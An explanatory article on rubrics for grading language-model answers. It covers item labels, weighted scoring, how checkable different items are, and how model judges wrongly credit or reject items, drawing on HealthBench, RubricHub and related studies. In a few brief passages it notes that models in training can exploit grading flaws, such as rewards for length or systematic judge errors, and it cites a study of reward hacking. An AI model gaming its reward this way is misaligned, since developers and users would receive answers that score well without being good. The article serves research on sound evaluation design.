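# Labels for grading-rubric items: telling verifiable facts from matters of judgment

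## Rubric items and the labels attached to them

A rubric is a list of criteria, or items, for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays. Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to a request) now use them to grade the models' answers. They often write a new rubric for each request, or prompt, because different prompts need different criteria. A rubric for a question about chest pain, for example, might include an item about calling an ambulance. The grader is usually a second language model, called the judge, but can also be a human grader. The grader marks each item as met or not met, or in some schemes gives it a score, and a formula combines the marks into one number for the answer.

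Authors often also give each item a label, such as "accuracy", "essential" or "subjective", that sorts it into a class. Whether these labels show how firm the grading is depends partly on why their authors created them, and those purposes vary a good deal. The names alone can suggest an answer, since "accuracy" sounds like something one could look up and "communication" like a matter of taste.

### From the classroom to the language model

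James Popham, a specialist in student testing, traced the history of the word "rubric" in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), an article for schoolteachers. Monks who copied sacred books opened each major section with a large red letter. The word comes from *ruber*, Latin for red, and by the mid-15th century it meant a section heading. A couple of decades before Popham wrote, measurement specialists who scored students' compositions began using it for their scoring rules. A rubric in his sense has criteria, a description of each level of quality on each criterion, and a strategy for combining the results. It is useful when students have to construct their answers, but unnecessary for multiple-choice tests.

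The rubrics that AI developers write are narrower. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in language-model research, distinguishes holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. The lists discussed here are mostly atomic. A strict educator would call them checklists, because they don't describe better and worse performance.

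Rubric items are also tied to a single task, which Popham counted as a flaw. His example was a set of criteria that fitted only one test question, about the materials that had to exist before vacuum bottles could come into wide use. He granted that such criteria make scoring faster and agreement between scorers much more likely. But a teacher cannot teach from them, and he advised anyone who had to choose between agreement and instructional value to choose instructional value. Model developers have nearly the opposite priorities. They need marks on thousands of answers from graders who agree, and no pupil has to learn from the criteria in the way Popham meant.

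In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a numerical reward moves it towards the ones that score well. This works in mathematics and programming because a program can compare the result with a known answer or run tests on the code. Most requests have no single correct output, so developers need another source of reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers, and notes its tendency to reward surface features such as length and formatting. A developer can also ask a judge for one grade from 1 to 10, but the grade alone doesn't show what it is based on. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists interpretability and control among the reasons for preferring a rubric. A developer can read the criteria, see which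 ones an answer failed, and change them.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 rubric items. A small model trained on single grades scored 23.9% on a held-out portion, and one trained with rubrics written for each prompt scored 35.9%. Part of that gain came from the reference answer given to the rubric writer, itself a language model. The score was 31.7% when the judge gave single grades but could see the reference answer, and 32.0% when the rubrics were written without one. HealthBench also scores by rubric, which suits the method. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and containing no errors, did worse than the prompt-specific lists. Gunjal and colleagues think this is because general criteria miss what the particular request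 calls for.

### How the items become a score

The basic formula is a weighted share. Let *c* be 1 if the answer meets an item and 0 if it does not, and let *w* be the item's weight. For a rubric of *k* items,

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

An answer scores 1 if it meets every item and 0 if it meets none. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a rubric of seven items and one of twenty.

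In an invented example, a woman asks for a note of at most 100 words to her father, who leaves cooked rice on the stove overnight and reheats it the next day. The rubric has four items, and there are two answers to grade.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave in cooked rice | 5 | met | met |
| Advises putting leftover rice in the refrigerator soon after the meal | 3 | met | met |
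| Contains no more than 100 words | 1 | not met (112 words) | met |
| Does not talk down to the father | 1 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 |

Answers A and B both score 0.9, so the scores don't show that the deduction from A is more certain than the deduction from B. Anyone can confirm A's lost point with a word counter, but another grader might find B's note merely brisk and not deduct the point.

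The scores also depend on the choice of weights. With equal weights, both answers would score 0.75. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. With those weights, both answers would score 2.0 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.87.

Some rubrics also contain penalties. Suppose the author adds an item with weight −2, "Recommends tasting the rice to see whether it is safe", and answer A does recommend it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, puts only the positive weights in the denominator, so answer A falls to (9 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7 and the best possible score stays at 1. If the penalties outweigh the points, the score is 0. It also sends each item to the judge in a separate request, so that a poor impression on one item does not affect the verdict on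 the next and developers can measure agreement between judges on each item.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole list with its importance labels and asking for a single grade, rather than adding up the items. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of AI systems that search for financial information, reports both the weighted share and a stricter measure, the proportion of questions on which a system meets every item.

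### What authors use labels for

FinFIRST also uses labels for reporting. Its 123 questions are worth 100 points each, and the 12,300 points are spread over 701 items. FinFIRST divides the points by the kind of work an item covers: 7,322 for finding raw information, 2,085 for verifying sources, and 2,893 for calculating and forming the answer. Readers can then see whether a system loses points in the search or in the arithmetic. HealthBench's axes, such as accuracy and completeness, serve the same purpose. For this use, the classes have to match distinctions that readers care about, and each class needs enough items for its score to be meaningful, but it doesn't matter how a grader settles any one item.

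Labels that set weights have to be ordered, and rubric authors have to apply the order consistently. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, has a language model label each item Critical, Major or Minor, and converts these labels to weights of 5, 3 and 1. Each item also gets a category, such as Factual Accuracy or Safety, which doesn't affect the score. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of research assistants on everyday tasks, keeps the importance label separate from the weight. Each item has an objective-or-subjective field, a priority label and a numerical weight, but only the weight affects the score.

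A label can also decide who or what checks an item. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images. They tag each rubric item by whether a program can check it. If one can, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the target, and a program compares the two. The available programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image. A judge gives the other items full, half or no credit.

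Labeling errors do much more harm in this use than in reporting. An item in the wrong reporting class distorts a chart, but an item sent to the wrong check gets a wrong mark, and Yu and colleagues point out that in training a systematic error of this kind becomes an incentive for the model. They also restrict the choice of programs so that an author can't rephrase a complicated judgment as a true-or-false statement, let the language model decide that it is true, and have the program confirm the word "true". Their principle is that a program should check a value taken from the answer, never a verdict that another model has already reached.

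Finally, labels and their definitions serve as instructions for the people or models that write the items. Tkachenko and colleagues' writing guide calls for objective statements that a grader can easily mark true or false. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives similar rules with examples. It rejects an item that credits an answer for naming any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, because the grader would have to look up the winners, but accepts the item once it lists the three names.

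A drawback of guidance like this is that it steers rubric writers towards whatever is easy to mark. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives nearly the opposite instruction, saying that a rubric must not be merely a checklist of points to mention. Its preferred items concern whether one part of an answer supports the next, or whether a passage advances the task at all. These qualities often separate a good answer from a padded one, but they are harder to mark.

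### Checkability

The rice example illustrates checkability. An item is checkable to the extent that competent graders with the same materials would reach the same verdict on it by a procedure they could state. The 100-word limit is almost completely checkable (graders might count a hyphenated word differently), and the item about talking down is much less so.

The materials belong in the definition because they can change the result. In *Rubricon*, the judge sees only the answer and one item at a time, not the original prompt. An item that credits an answer for mentioning the male lead of the 2021 film *Dune* can be hard to grade this way, because the judge may not have the actor's name. Writing "Timothée Chalamet" into the item removes this difficulty.

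The condition about a procedure is there because agreement alone is too easy to get. Graders who share a habit will agree, and a judge will agree with itself, so consistent verdicts are weak evidence about the items. When Wang and colleagues ran one judge three times over the same reports, it returned identical verdicts on 99.0% of the items but matched the human graders' verdicts on only 75.6%.

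How easily an item can be checked is separate from how important it is. In the rice rubric, the word limit is the easiest item to check and carries the lowest weight. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning with rubrics written by experts, describes one tier of items, planning judgments that appear in none of the supplied documents, as both the most valuable and the hardest. It records each item's importance in a separate field. Yu and colleagues also store the verification tag separately from the weight and the essential-or-additional label.

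The distinction between verifiable facts and matters of judgment is also separate from subject matter, as two items from Gunjal and colleagues show. One, written for a question about a patient with severe acidosis, requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The other, from their fixed list, requires correct information without factual errors. Applied to the same answer, both items are medical and factual. A grader can check the first by looking for a number and a time, but for the second must examine every claim and decide which errors count. Much of the difference comes from wording, and Shan and Shao stress that rubrics are natural-language texts whose ambiguity affects the results. In the advice item above, "soon after the meal" leaves two careful graders more room to disagree than "within two hours" would.

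### Is every item verifiable, or only some?

The literature is divided on this point. Chen and colleagues define a rubric by four properties: its criteria are put into words (explicitness), organised through stated relationships (structuredness), divided into units that do not depend on one another (decomposability), and designed for independent and reproducible evaluation (verifiability). By that definition, an unverifiable item is defective, so a label that separates verifiable items from the rest should only flag mistakes.

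But other papers sort their items this way without treating either group as defective. Yu and colleagues call the items that no program can settle "fuzzy" and keep them in the rubric on purpose. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), contains both positions. It describes all 2,159 of its items as independently verifiable, then a few lines later divides them into deterministic checks, such as whether a required file exists, and judgment-based checks, such as whether the reasoning is coherent.

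Some of this difference is over the meaning of "verifiable". Chen and colleagues use the word as a standard for writing items, which requires that a grader can judge an item on its own and that another grader could repeat the judgment. Yu and colleagues use it to mean that a program can check the item against a known target. An item can be verifiable in the first sense and fuzzy in the second, as the item about the father's feelings probably is.

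But neither sense of the word quite means checkability. Chen and colleagues' property is a design aim, and an author can aim for reproducible grading without achieving it. Yu and colleagues' tag separates the items a program can decide from all the others, so an item that any two readers would mark alike falls in the same group as one on which experts would disagree. The most widely used labels, for quality dimension and for importance, were not made to record checkability, though they might still track it. A label would be informative if, for example, different graders reliably reached the same verdict on accuracy items or essential items, by a procedure they could state, but not on communication items or optional ones. The remaining question is whether the labels in use mark a real difference in checkability.

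## What a grader has to do to check an item

Rubric items that look alike can require very different work from a grader. A limit of 200 words is a mechanical item because a program can check it from the answer's text alone. "States that ice floats because it is less dense than water" is a presence check, in which the grader looks for something the rubric already specifies. "Contains no scientific errors" is a truth check because the grader has to find out whether the answer's claims are correct. "Is clear enough for a ten-year-old" is a judgment item because the grader has to decide whether a quality of the answer, here its clarity, is good enough. A label that tracked checkability would have to distinguish between at least some of these tasks.

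### Mechanical items

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes only between mechanical items and everything else. It pairs about 110,000 prompts with rubrics that language models wrote with access to reference answers. A program uses fixed rules to check the "verifiable" items, such as those on format or word count, and a judge grades the "semantic" items, which include reasoning depth and tone.

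An item that specifies a number can still require judgment. If an item requires exactly three recommendations, a program can count numbered lines, but before counting recommendations, a grader has to decide whether "rest and drink plenty of fluids" is one or two.

The same problem arises in the method of Yu and colleagues, because a language model must find the value in the answer before a program can compare it with the target. They give the language model neither the target nor the image that the question is about, since a model given the image could supply a fact that the answer never states.

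A judge can make errors on a mechanical item that a program would not make. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required the text shown to the user to be in Chinese. The judge credited English text because it matched the language of the user's prompt, which is a sensible rule in general but was not what the rubric required.

### Presence checks and truth checks

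"States that X" and "contains no false statements" both sound factual, but they differ in whether the item's writer or the grader decides what is true. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, quotes an item of each sort. One requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The other reads "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions."

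To check the plasma item, a grader needs to understand the sentence but doesn't need to know whether it is true, because the item's author has already decided that. If the author was wrong, a careful grader will still mark the item met, and the answer will get credit for a mistake. To check the item about incorrect statements, the grader has to decide whether every medical claim in the answer is true.

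The two items also require different evidence. A grader can prove that an answer meets the plasma item by pointing to one passage. For the other item, the grader can fail an answer on one false sentence but must check the whole text to pass it. An answer that says nothing also passes. *VERDI* (2026), a method for estimating the confidence of a judge's verdicts, handles this with a separate item on whether the text contains any attributed factual claims. If it contains none, the later accuracy items are trivially met.

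A grader checking an item worded "correctly states that X" only has to see whether the response states X, not whether X is true, because the item already supplies the fact. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort items by whether they require or forbid content, and their instructions explicitly count items with this wording as being about presence.

Items are harder to check when they look like presence checks but leave the grader to find the correct answer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives as a faulty example a rubric for totaling 30 invoices that awards ten points if "Totals are correct". Its sound example, for a task of extracting email addresses, lists the right addresses. The guide rightly treats a missing answer key as a different fault from subjective wording, since invoice totals are not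 a matter of taste. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "implicit facts" for criteria that no automated judge can verify from the rubric text alone. Tkachenko and colleagues try to prevent this problem when they generate items by requiring an identified source of truth for any item that demands particular names, numbers, dates or quotations.

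Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much an answer key helps a grader. Six configurations of cheaper language models graded answers to twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, first with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, then with neither. Lin measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, when in Lin's words "grading turns back into answering", agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

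Without the key, the judges still spread their scores as widely as before on a mathematics question and one civics question, which they could work out for themselves. Where they could check an answer only against the key, the spread shrank to between 30% and 36% of its earlier size. Reasoning effort had made almost no difference with the key, but without it the judges that reasoned longer stayed closer to the original scores. The experiment used only twelve questions and no human marked the answers, so it shows that the models became less consistent with one another, not how often they were wrong. But a judge that has to check whether a claim is true, with no reference material, is in much the same position as Lin's judges without the key.

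Under Ryu and colleagues' instructions for truth checks on medical answers, a language model first splits the answer into units of about a sentence each. The judge then marks each unit correct, incorrect, uncertain or not applicable. "Not applicable" is for sentences that assert nothing checkable, such as an offer of further help. A unit is incorrect if any of its claims is wrong or if it applies a true statement to the wrong situation. Hedged claims are held to the same standard, because "may help" still asserts that the help is real. If the judge can't confirm a very specific figure, the verdict is "uncertain", however plausible the figure seems. A yes-or-no rubric item has no "uncertain" option, so someone has to decide whether a claim the grader couldn't confirm counts as an error.

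Ryu and colleagues also compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 medical answers. Four of the five agreed with the majority less on factual correctness than on whether the answer met its rubric items. The difference was small for the best judge overall (correlations of 0.703 on correctness and 0.719 on rubric items) and large for the worst (0.350 and 0.591). The fifth judge agreed more on factual correctness. The comparison is only suggestive, because the judges marked single sentences for correctness but whole rubric items in the other task.

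A source document makes a truth check much easier because the grader no longer needs to know the subject. *VERDI* includes one item on whether the document supports each factual claim in the text, and another on whether details such as dates and quantities match. The grader is then checking whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a claim that repeats a mistake in the document would pass.

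### Judgment items

Mahmoud and colleagues quote an item that requires clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand. Two graders can agree on what every word in the answer means and still disagree about this item because they lack a common threshold. For example, they may differ on whether "hypertension" is jargon, or whether one unexplained term matters in a page of plain prose.

It is also hard to point to the evidence for some items. Ryu and colleagues have a judge match each satisfied item to the sentences that satisfy it, except for items about tone, organization or consistency. For those, the judge must name the whole response, since any single sentence would be only an example.

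An author can make such an item easier to check by replacing it with a mechanical one, such as a list of banned technical terms in place of the jargon item. But an answer could avoid every term on the list and still be too tangled for any layperson to follow, so the new item is narrower than the old one.

Items about the user's circumstances are difficult for another reason. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that model judges tend to overlook the emotional, financial and access-related context in healthcare items, even when the answers they grade are medically accurate. Suppose a patient says she can't afford her tablets. "Takes the patient's finances into account" is a judgment item, and a judge that grades mainly on medical accuracy may pass an answer that recommends an expensive brand. "Mentions that a cheaper generic version exists" is a presence check and much easier to mark,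 but it gives no credit to an answer that directs her to a program that would pay for the tablets.

### How much weight each task carries

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 items from 500 RubricHub prompts by what each item requires the judge to check, and did the same for HealthBench. The percentages below are shares of the total rubric weight, not the number of items, and the examples are shortened from theirs.

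| Category | Example | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for a condition | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Entity enumeration | Lists at least three symptoms of a condition | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
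| Style and communication | Uses clear, jargon-free language | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| Other | | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the first five categories presence-based, because an answer earns points in them for containing something. These categories carry 90.2% of the weight in RubricHub and 76.1% in HealthBench. Verified correctness and constraints are absence-based, and together they carry 8.6% in RubricHub and 22.5% in HealthBench. The gap is smaller in HealthBench partly because its physicians wrote some items with negative points for things an answer should not do.

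This grouping differs from the division between presence checks and truth checks. Its presence-based group includes the item about jargon, which is a judgment item. It has no category for mechanical items, so a word limit would presumably go under style or constraints. Negative points don't reliably mark an absence-based item. In the judge instructions of *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a "pitfall" can be a mistake or an omission, so the judge may have to answer "PRESENT" because something is missing. An item that penalizes an answer for leaving out a warning is still a presence check, but it applies when the warning is missing.

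Topic mentions, enumerations, assertions and disclaimers together make up 79.0% of the weight in RubricHub and 67.5% in HealthBench, while truth checks make up 3.6% and 7.8%. Presence checks would therefore carry most of the weight if each category contained only what its name suggests. But Mahmoud and colleagues do not report checking the sorting against a human's, and several of their examples fit their categories badly.

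The HealthBench item "Places a form of hormonal contraception under a category of non-hormonal contraception" describes a factual error. The classifier filed it as a constraint, which is understandable because the item describes something the answer should not do. To check it, the grader has to know which methods are hormonal. If an answer lists "IUD" as non-hormonal, the grader has to know that only some intrauterine devices release hormones, and then decide whether the unqualified word is a mistake. Similarly, for the RubricHub constraint about fabricated eligibility criteria, a grader has to look up the real criteria to recognize an invented one, unless the rubric or the prompt supplies them.

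Presence-based items can also require truth checks. "Lists at least three symptoms of X" doesn't specify which symptoms count, so a grader who doesn't know the condition can count the symptoms in an answer but can't mark the item. Two of HealthBench's examples are odd. Its example of an enumeration requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions, which is a single assertion. Its example for style, "Non-health professionals in this context have low health literacy," describes readers, so a grader would have to guess what it requires of the answer.

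The figures of 3.6% and 7.8% therefore probably underestimate how much truth-checking these rubrics require. If every constraint and every enumeration were a truth check, the shares would be 26.5% and 35.1%. Both assumptions are surely too strong, but even then assertions, topic mentions and disclaimers would make up more than half the weight in each collection. So most of the weight in these rubrics goes to whether the answer says a particular thing.

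### Deciding what counts as saying it

Even when the item's author has established that it is true, the grader must decide whether the answer states it. Answers rarely repeat an item word for word. They paraphrase it, cover only half of it, or leave part of it for the reader to infer.

Developers try to settle such cases in the judge's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues tell the judge to count an item with several parts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them. They make an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including". If an item asks for practical ways to save electricity, such as lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, an answer that mentions only the bulbs meets it. *RuACT* (2026), another method for training with rubrics, applies both rules, as do Ryu and colleagues in one of their prompts.

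The exception can go against what an author meant. Someone who writes "lists the warning signs that need emergency care, including chest pain" may well intend that chest pain must appear, but under these instructions it doesn't have to.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets stricter rules. The judge must give partial satisfaction a 0, treat "exactly", "at least" and "at most" as different requirements, and go by meaning instead of matching keywords. A half-complete answer could get no points from this judge and half the points from Yu and colleagues' judge, even if both followed their rules correctly.

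Judges also break the rules they are given. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 verdicts in which one judge marked an item met and three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all marked it not met. The answers came from models being trained on medical and scientific questions. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the item and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the credit was wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, and a smaller model assigned each case to one of them. The sample answers in the table are invented, and all respond to the item about plasma volume, red cell mass and hemodilution.

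| Error | Share | An answer that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer met only part of a compound item | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. |
| The judge treated implied content as stated | 34.6% | Blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy because of the extra plasma. |
| The judge matched the content imprecisely | 29.4% | Blood volume increases in pregnancy. |

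In almost all of the first group, the item joined two conditions and the judge accepted an answer that met only one (32.9% of all cases). In the rest, the judge accepted an incomplete list. The cases of implied content divide fairly evenly between claims that the judge inferred (17.9%) and main claims that lacked a required reason, contrast or qualification (16.6%). In most of the imprecise matches, the judge accepted an answer that was only on the right topic (21.1%). In the others, it accepted a related but different concept.

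These divisions are not sharp. The first sample answer omits hemodilution, which one reader might call a missing condition and another a missing explanation. The second is harder to judge because it doesn't compare plasma with red cells, but more plasma dilutes the blood only if red cells don't increase in proportion, so a doctor might reasonably say the comparison is implied. A strict reader would say the item requires the answer to state it. Both readers understand the answer and the physiology but disagree about how explicit an answer has to be.

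In this count, a credit is "wrong" if three language models unanimously rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared that measure with human experts' pass and fail marks on about 3,200 items in medicine and roughly as many in science. Agreement was 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Each model's agreement with the experts was within the range that HealthBench reports between human graders. These tests used different rubrics and answers from the main study, so they show that the three models are competent graders in general, not that their verdict was right in each of the 53,447 cases.

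One part of the count is more doubtful. The verdicts came from two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and the weaker one gave about seven times as many rejected credits. GPT-OSS-120B gave perhaps one in eight of them, and in those cases an expert might sometimes have sided with it, because it scored 80.2 and 80.1 against the same experts, about the same as the three models that overruled it. The three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubrics are difficult to verify in general, not that one model is weak. The similar proportions are also what one would expect if the items themselves could be read in more than one way.

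The count covers only credit that a judge gave too easily, but judges also wrongly withhold credit. On a separate set of medical answers, measured against the majority verdict of the three models, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of items and wrongly rejected 6.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* likewise finds that some judges overlook stated requirements and some add their own. For example, one item required a programmer to merge similar software tests into shared ones with variable inputs. GPT-5.4 found some tests in this form but overlooked the repetitive ones that remained, and marked the item met.

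Rubric writers can remove some of this uncertainty by writing narrower items. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* splits every item that joins conditions with "and", which it says guarantees an unambiguous pass or fail. Splitting would help with the 32.9% of cases in which a judge accepted one condition out of two, but would do little about implied content and imprecise matching, which together make up 64.0%. It can also lose the connection between conditions. If plasma and red cells were in one item and hemodilution in another, an answer could meet both without saying that one leads to the other. Tkachenko and colleagues allow a combined item when its elements only make sense together, so the plasma item would not be split.

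## Labels by quality dimension: accuracy, completeness, communication and context

HealthBench, a medical test for language models that OpenAI released in May 2025, uses conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. Earlier medical tests mostly used multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams, which can't show whether a model would ask a patient what other medicines she takes. A Stanford researcher quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* said that models were already scoring close to 100% on those tests. OpenAI produced the HealthBench conversations partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, and it selected them for difficulty. Each conversation has just under ten rubric items on average.

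HealthBench has two sets of labels, which National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists in full. The seven themes describe conversations: emergency referrals, global health, work with health data, context-seeking, handling uncertainty, choosing how much detail to give, and fitting the wording to the reader's expertise. The five axes describe the quality that an item tests: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Some theme names resemble axis names. An item about a drug dose can be on the accuracy axis even if its conversation belongs to the context-seeking theme, so a score for that theme is not a score for context awareness.

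### The five axes

In an invented example, a man of 70 with a sore knee asks whether he can take ibuprofen. He pastes in the leaflet from the packet and asks for an answer of no more than 100 words, based only on the leaflet. A physician might write two items for each axis:

| Axis | Invented item | Checking task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | States that the limit without medical advice is 1,200 mg a day | Presence check |
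| Accuracy | Is consistent with the best available evidence | Truth check, plus a judgment about which evidence is best |
| Completeness | Mentions that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | Presence check |
| Completeness | Covers all the risks that matter at his age | Judgment about which risks matter, then a presence check for each |
| Communication quality | Contains no sentence of more than 25 words | Mechanical |
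| Communication quality | Is easy for a layperson to follow | Judgment |
| Context awareness | Asks whether he takes a blood thinner | Presence check |
| Context awareness | Takes proper account of his age | Judgment |
| Instruction following | Contains no more than 100 words | Mechanical |
| Instruction following | Uses only information from the leaflet | Truth check against a document |

The table shows what each axis can contain, not how often HealthBench's physicians wrote each kind of item.

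To check the accuracy item about 1,200 mg, a grader only has to look for a number. But an answer that never mentions a daily limit fails this item without containing any error, and the physician could just as well have put the item under completeness. A low accuracy score can therefore come partly from omissions. The item about the best available evidence is much harder to check. The grader has to know the research on ibuprofen and, where trials and guidelines conflict, decide which to follow, and two good doctors could decide differently. Such open-ended items are probably a small part of HealthBench, since Mahmoud and colleagues' category for verified correctness accounts for only 7.8% of the benchmark's weight.

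Published items from *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of professional work from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, show the same range. One legal item, tagged "Accuracy", requires the answer to cite Article 761 of the Civil Code for the definition of factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices. A grader can check that by looking for the article number. Another item with the same tag is for a task in which the model writes a play about a meeting between Confucius and Socrates. It requires every historical detail to be accurate and the history to drive the philosophical debate instead of merely serving the plot. The grader has to check the facts and judge the playwriting, then give a single yes or no for both.

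Completeness always involves a judgment about what an answer needed to include, made by either the physician who writes the item or the grader who applies it. If an item names stomach bleeding, the physician has already decided that it matters, and the grader only has to check whether the answer mentions it. The grader has to decide which risks matter when an item is worded "all the risks that matter". Naming specific risks makes grading more consistent, but a second physician might have chosen different ones.

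Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *RubricBench* of how much these choices can vary. They collected 1,147 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and had experts write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. They compared the experts' items with those that language models wrote using five methods. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics included 26.3% to 53.8% of the experts' items, and 54.1% to 76.2% of the models' items matched none of the experts'. The matching was strict, because two items counted as the same only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Some of the unmatched items were probably sensible requirements that the experts had left out. The study also compared experts only with models, so it doesn't show how much two experts would differ.

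The choice of items greatly affected the results. On 100 of the prompts, human evaluators picked the better answer 92.0% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61.0% with rubrics written by a model. The evaluators could read and apply both kinds of rubric, but the model's rubrics often tested the wrong things. So graders could all agree on whether an answer mentions stomach bleeding even if that item didn't belong in the rubric.

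Items about communication are often judgments. *Xpertbench* has an item tagged "Language Expression" that asks for fluent, concise and literary language, and no procedure would settle whether a response is literary enough. But an author who thinks long sentences confuse patients can set a limit of 25 words per sentence, which a program can check. The label can also depend on the author's reason for including an item. A limit of 100 words belongs under instruction following if the user asked for it, and under communication quality if the physician thought a short answer would be clearer, although the same program could check it in both cases.

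Labels about form can also cover questions of fact. The rubric for the Confucius play has an item tagged "Format Structure" that requires the play to meet five conditions, including using a complete script format and not altering key historical facts. A reader who saw only the tag might give this item to a program that checks layout, which would miss any historical errors.

Context awareness items can be easy to verify, even though the axis sounds like the vaguest of the five. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The expert's rubric requires the answer to say that key figures are missing, ask for them, and avoid a calculation based on guesses. Almost anyone could check these items by reading the answer. The model's rubric for the same prompt instead tested whether the arithmetic was right given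 some assumed rate, which sounds like a more factual requirement. But it failed an answer that asked for the rate and passed the one the expert rejected, which made up a rate of 3%.

Other context items depend much more on the grader's judgment. Zhang and colleagues note that a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes, even though the user mentions neither. A rubric author can turn these needs into presence checks by naming them in the item. If the item only says "suits elderly walkers", each grader has to decide how many breaks are enough and whether a short flight of steps is acceptable.

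How to check instruction following depends on the instruction. In the ibuprofen example, a program can check the word limit, but the grader has to compare each claim with the leaflet to see whether the answer used anything else. If the man had asked for a reassuring answer, the grader would have to judge its tone.

### Three other sets of dimensions

Other authors divide quality differently, and the same label can mean different things in different collections. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images such as charts, documents and geometry diagrams. They use three labels. Visual faithfulness means the answer reflects what is in the image, reasoning consistency means its conclusions follow from what the image shows, and instruction following means it meets the requirements in the prompt. Of their 352,938 items, 59.3% are about visual faithfulness,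 28.7% about reasoning and 11.9% about instructions. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote and labeled all of them. The researchers told it to make visual faithfulness items the majority, so the shares largely reflect that choice.

The judge scores "visual faithfulness" without seeing the image, although the name suggests a comparison with it. It receives the answer and one item at a time. Gemini saw the image when it wrote the items and had to include the relevant detail in the wording, for example that a chart shows an 80% rise in revenue in February. The judge then checks whether the answer agrees with that text. If the chart shows an 8% rise and Gemini misread it, the judge will credit the misreading and fail a correct answer. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can pass into the reward. In their system, the label describes a truth check that Gemini was supposed to make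 when it wrote the item, while the judge makes only a presence check.

A judge given the image might misread the chart or supply a detail that the answer left out, the same risk that led Yu and colleagues to withhold images. A fixed text also makes the judge's verdicts easier to repeat and lets a developer see what the judge was checking. But a high score for visual faithfulness shows only that the answers agree with Gemini's account of the images, so its value depends on how accurate that account is.

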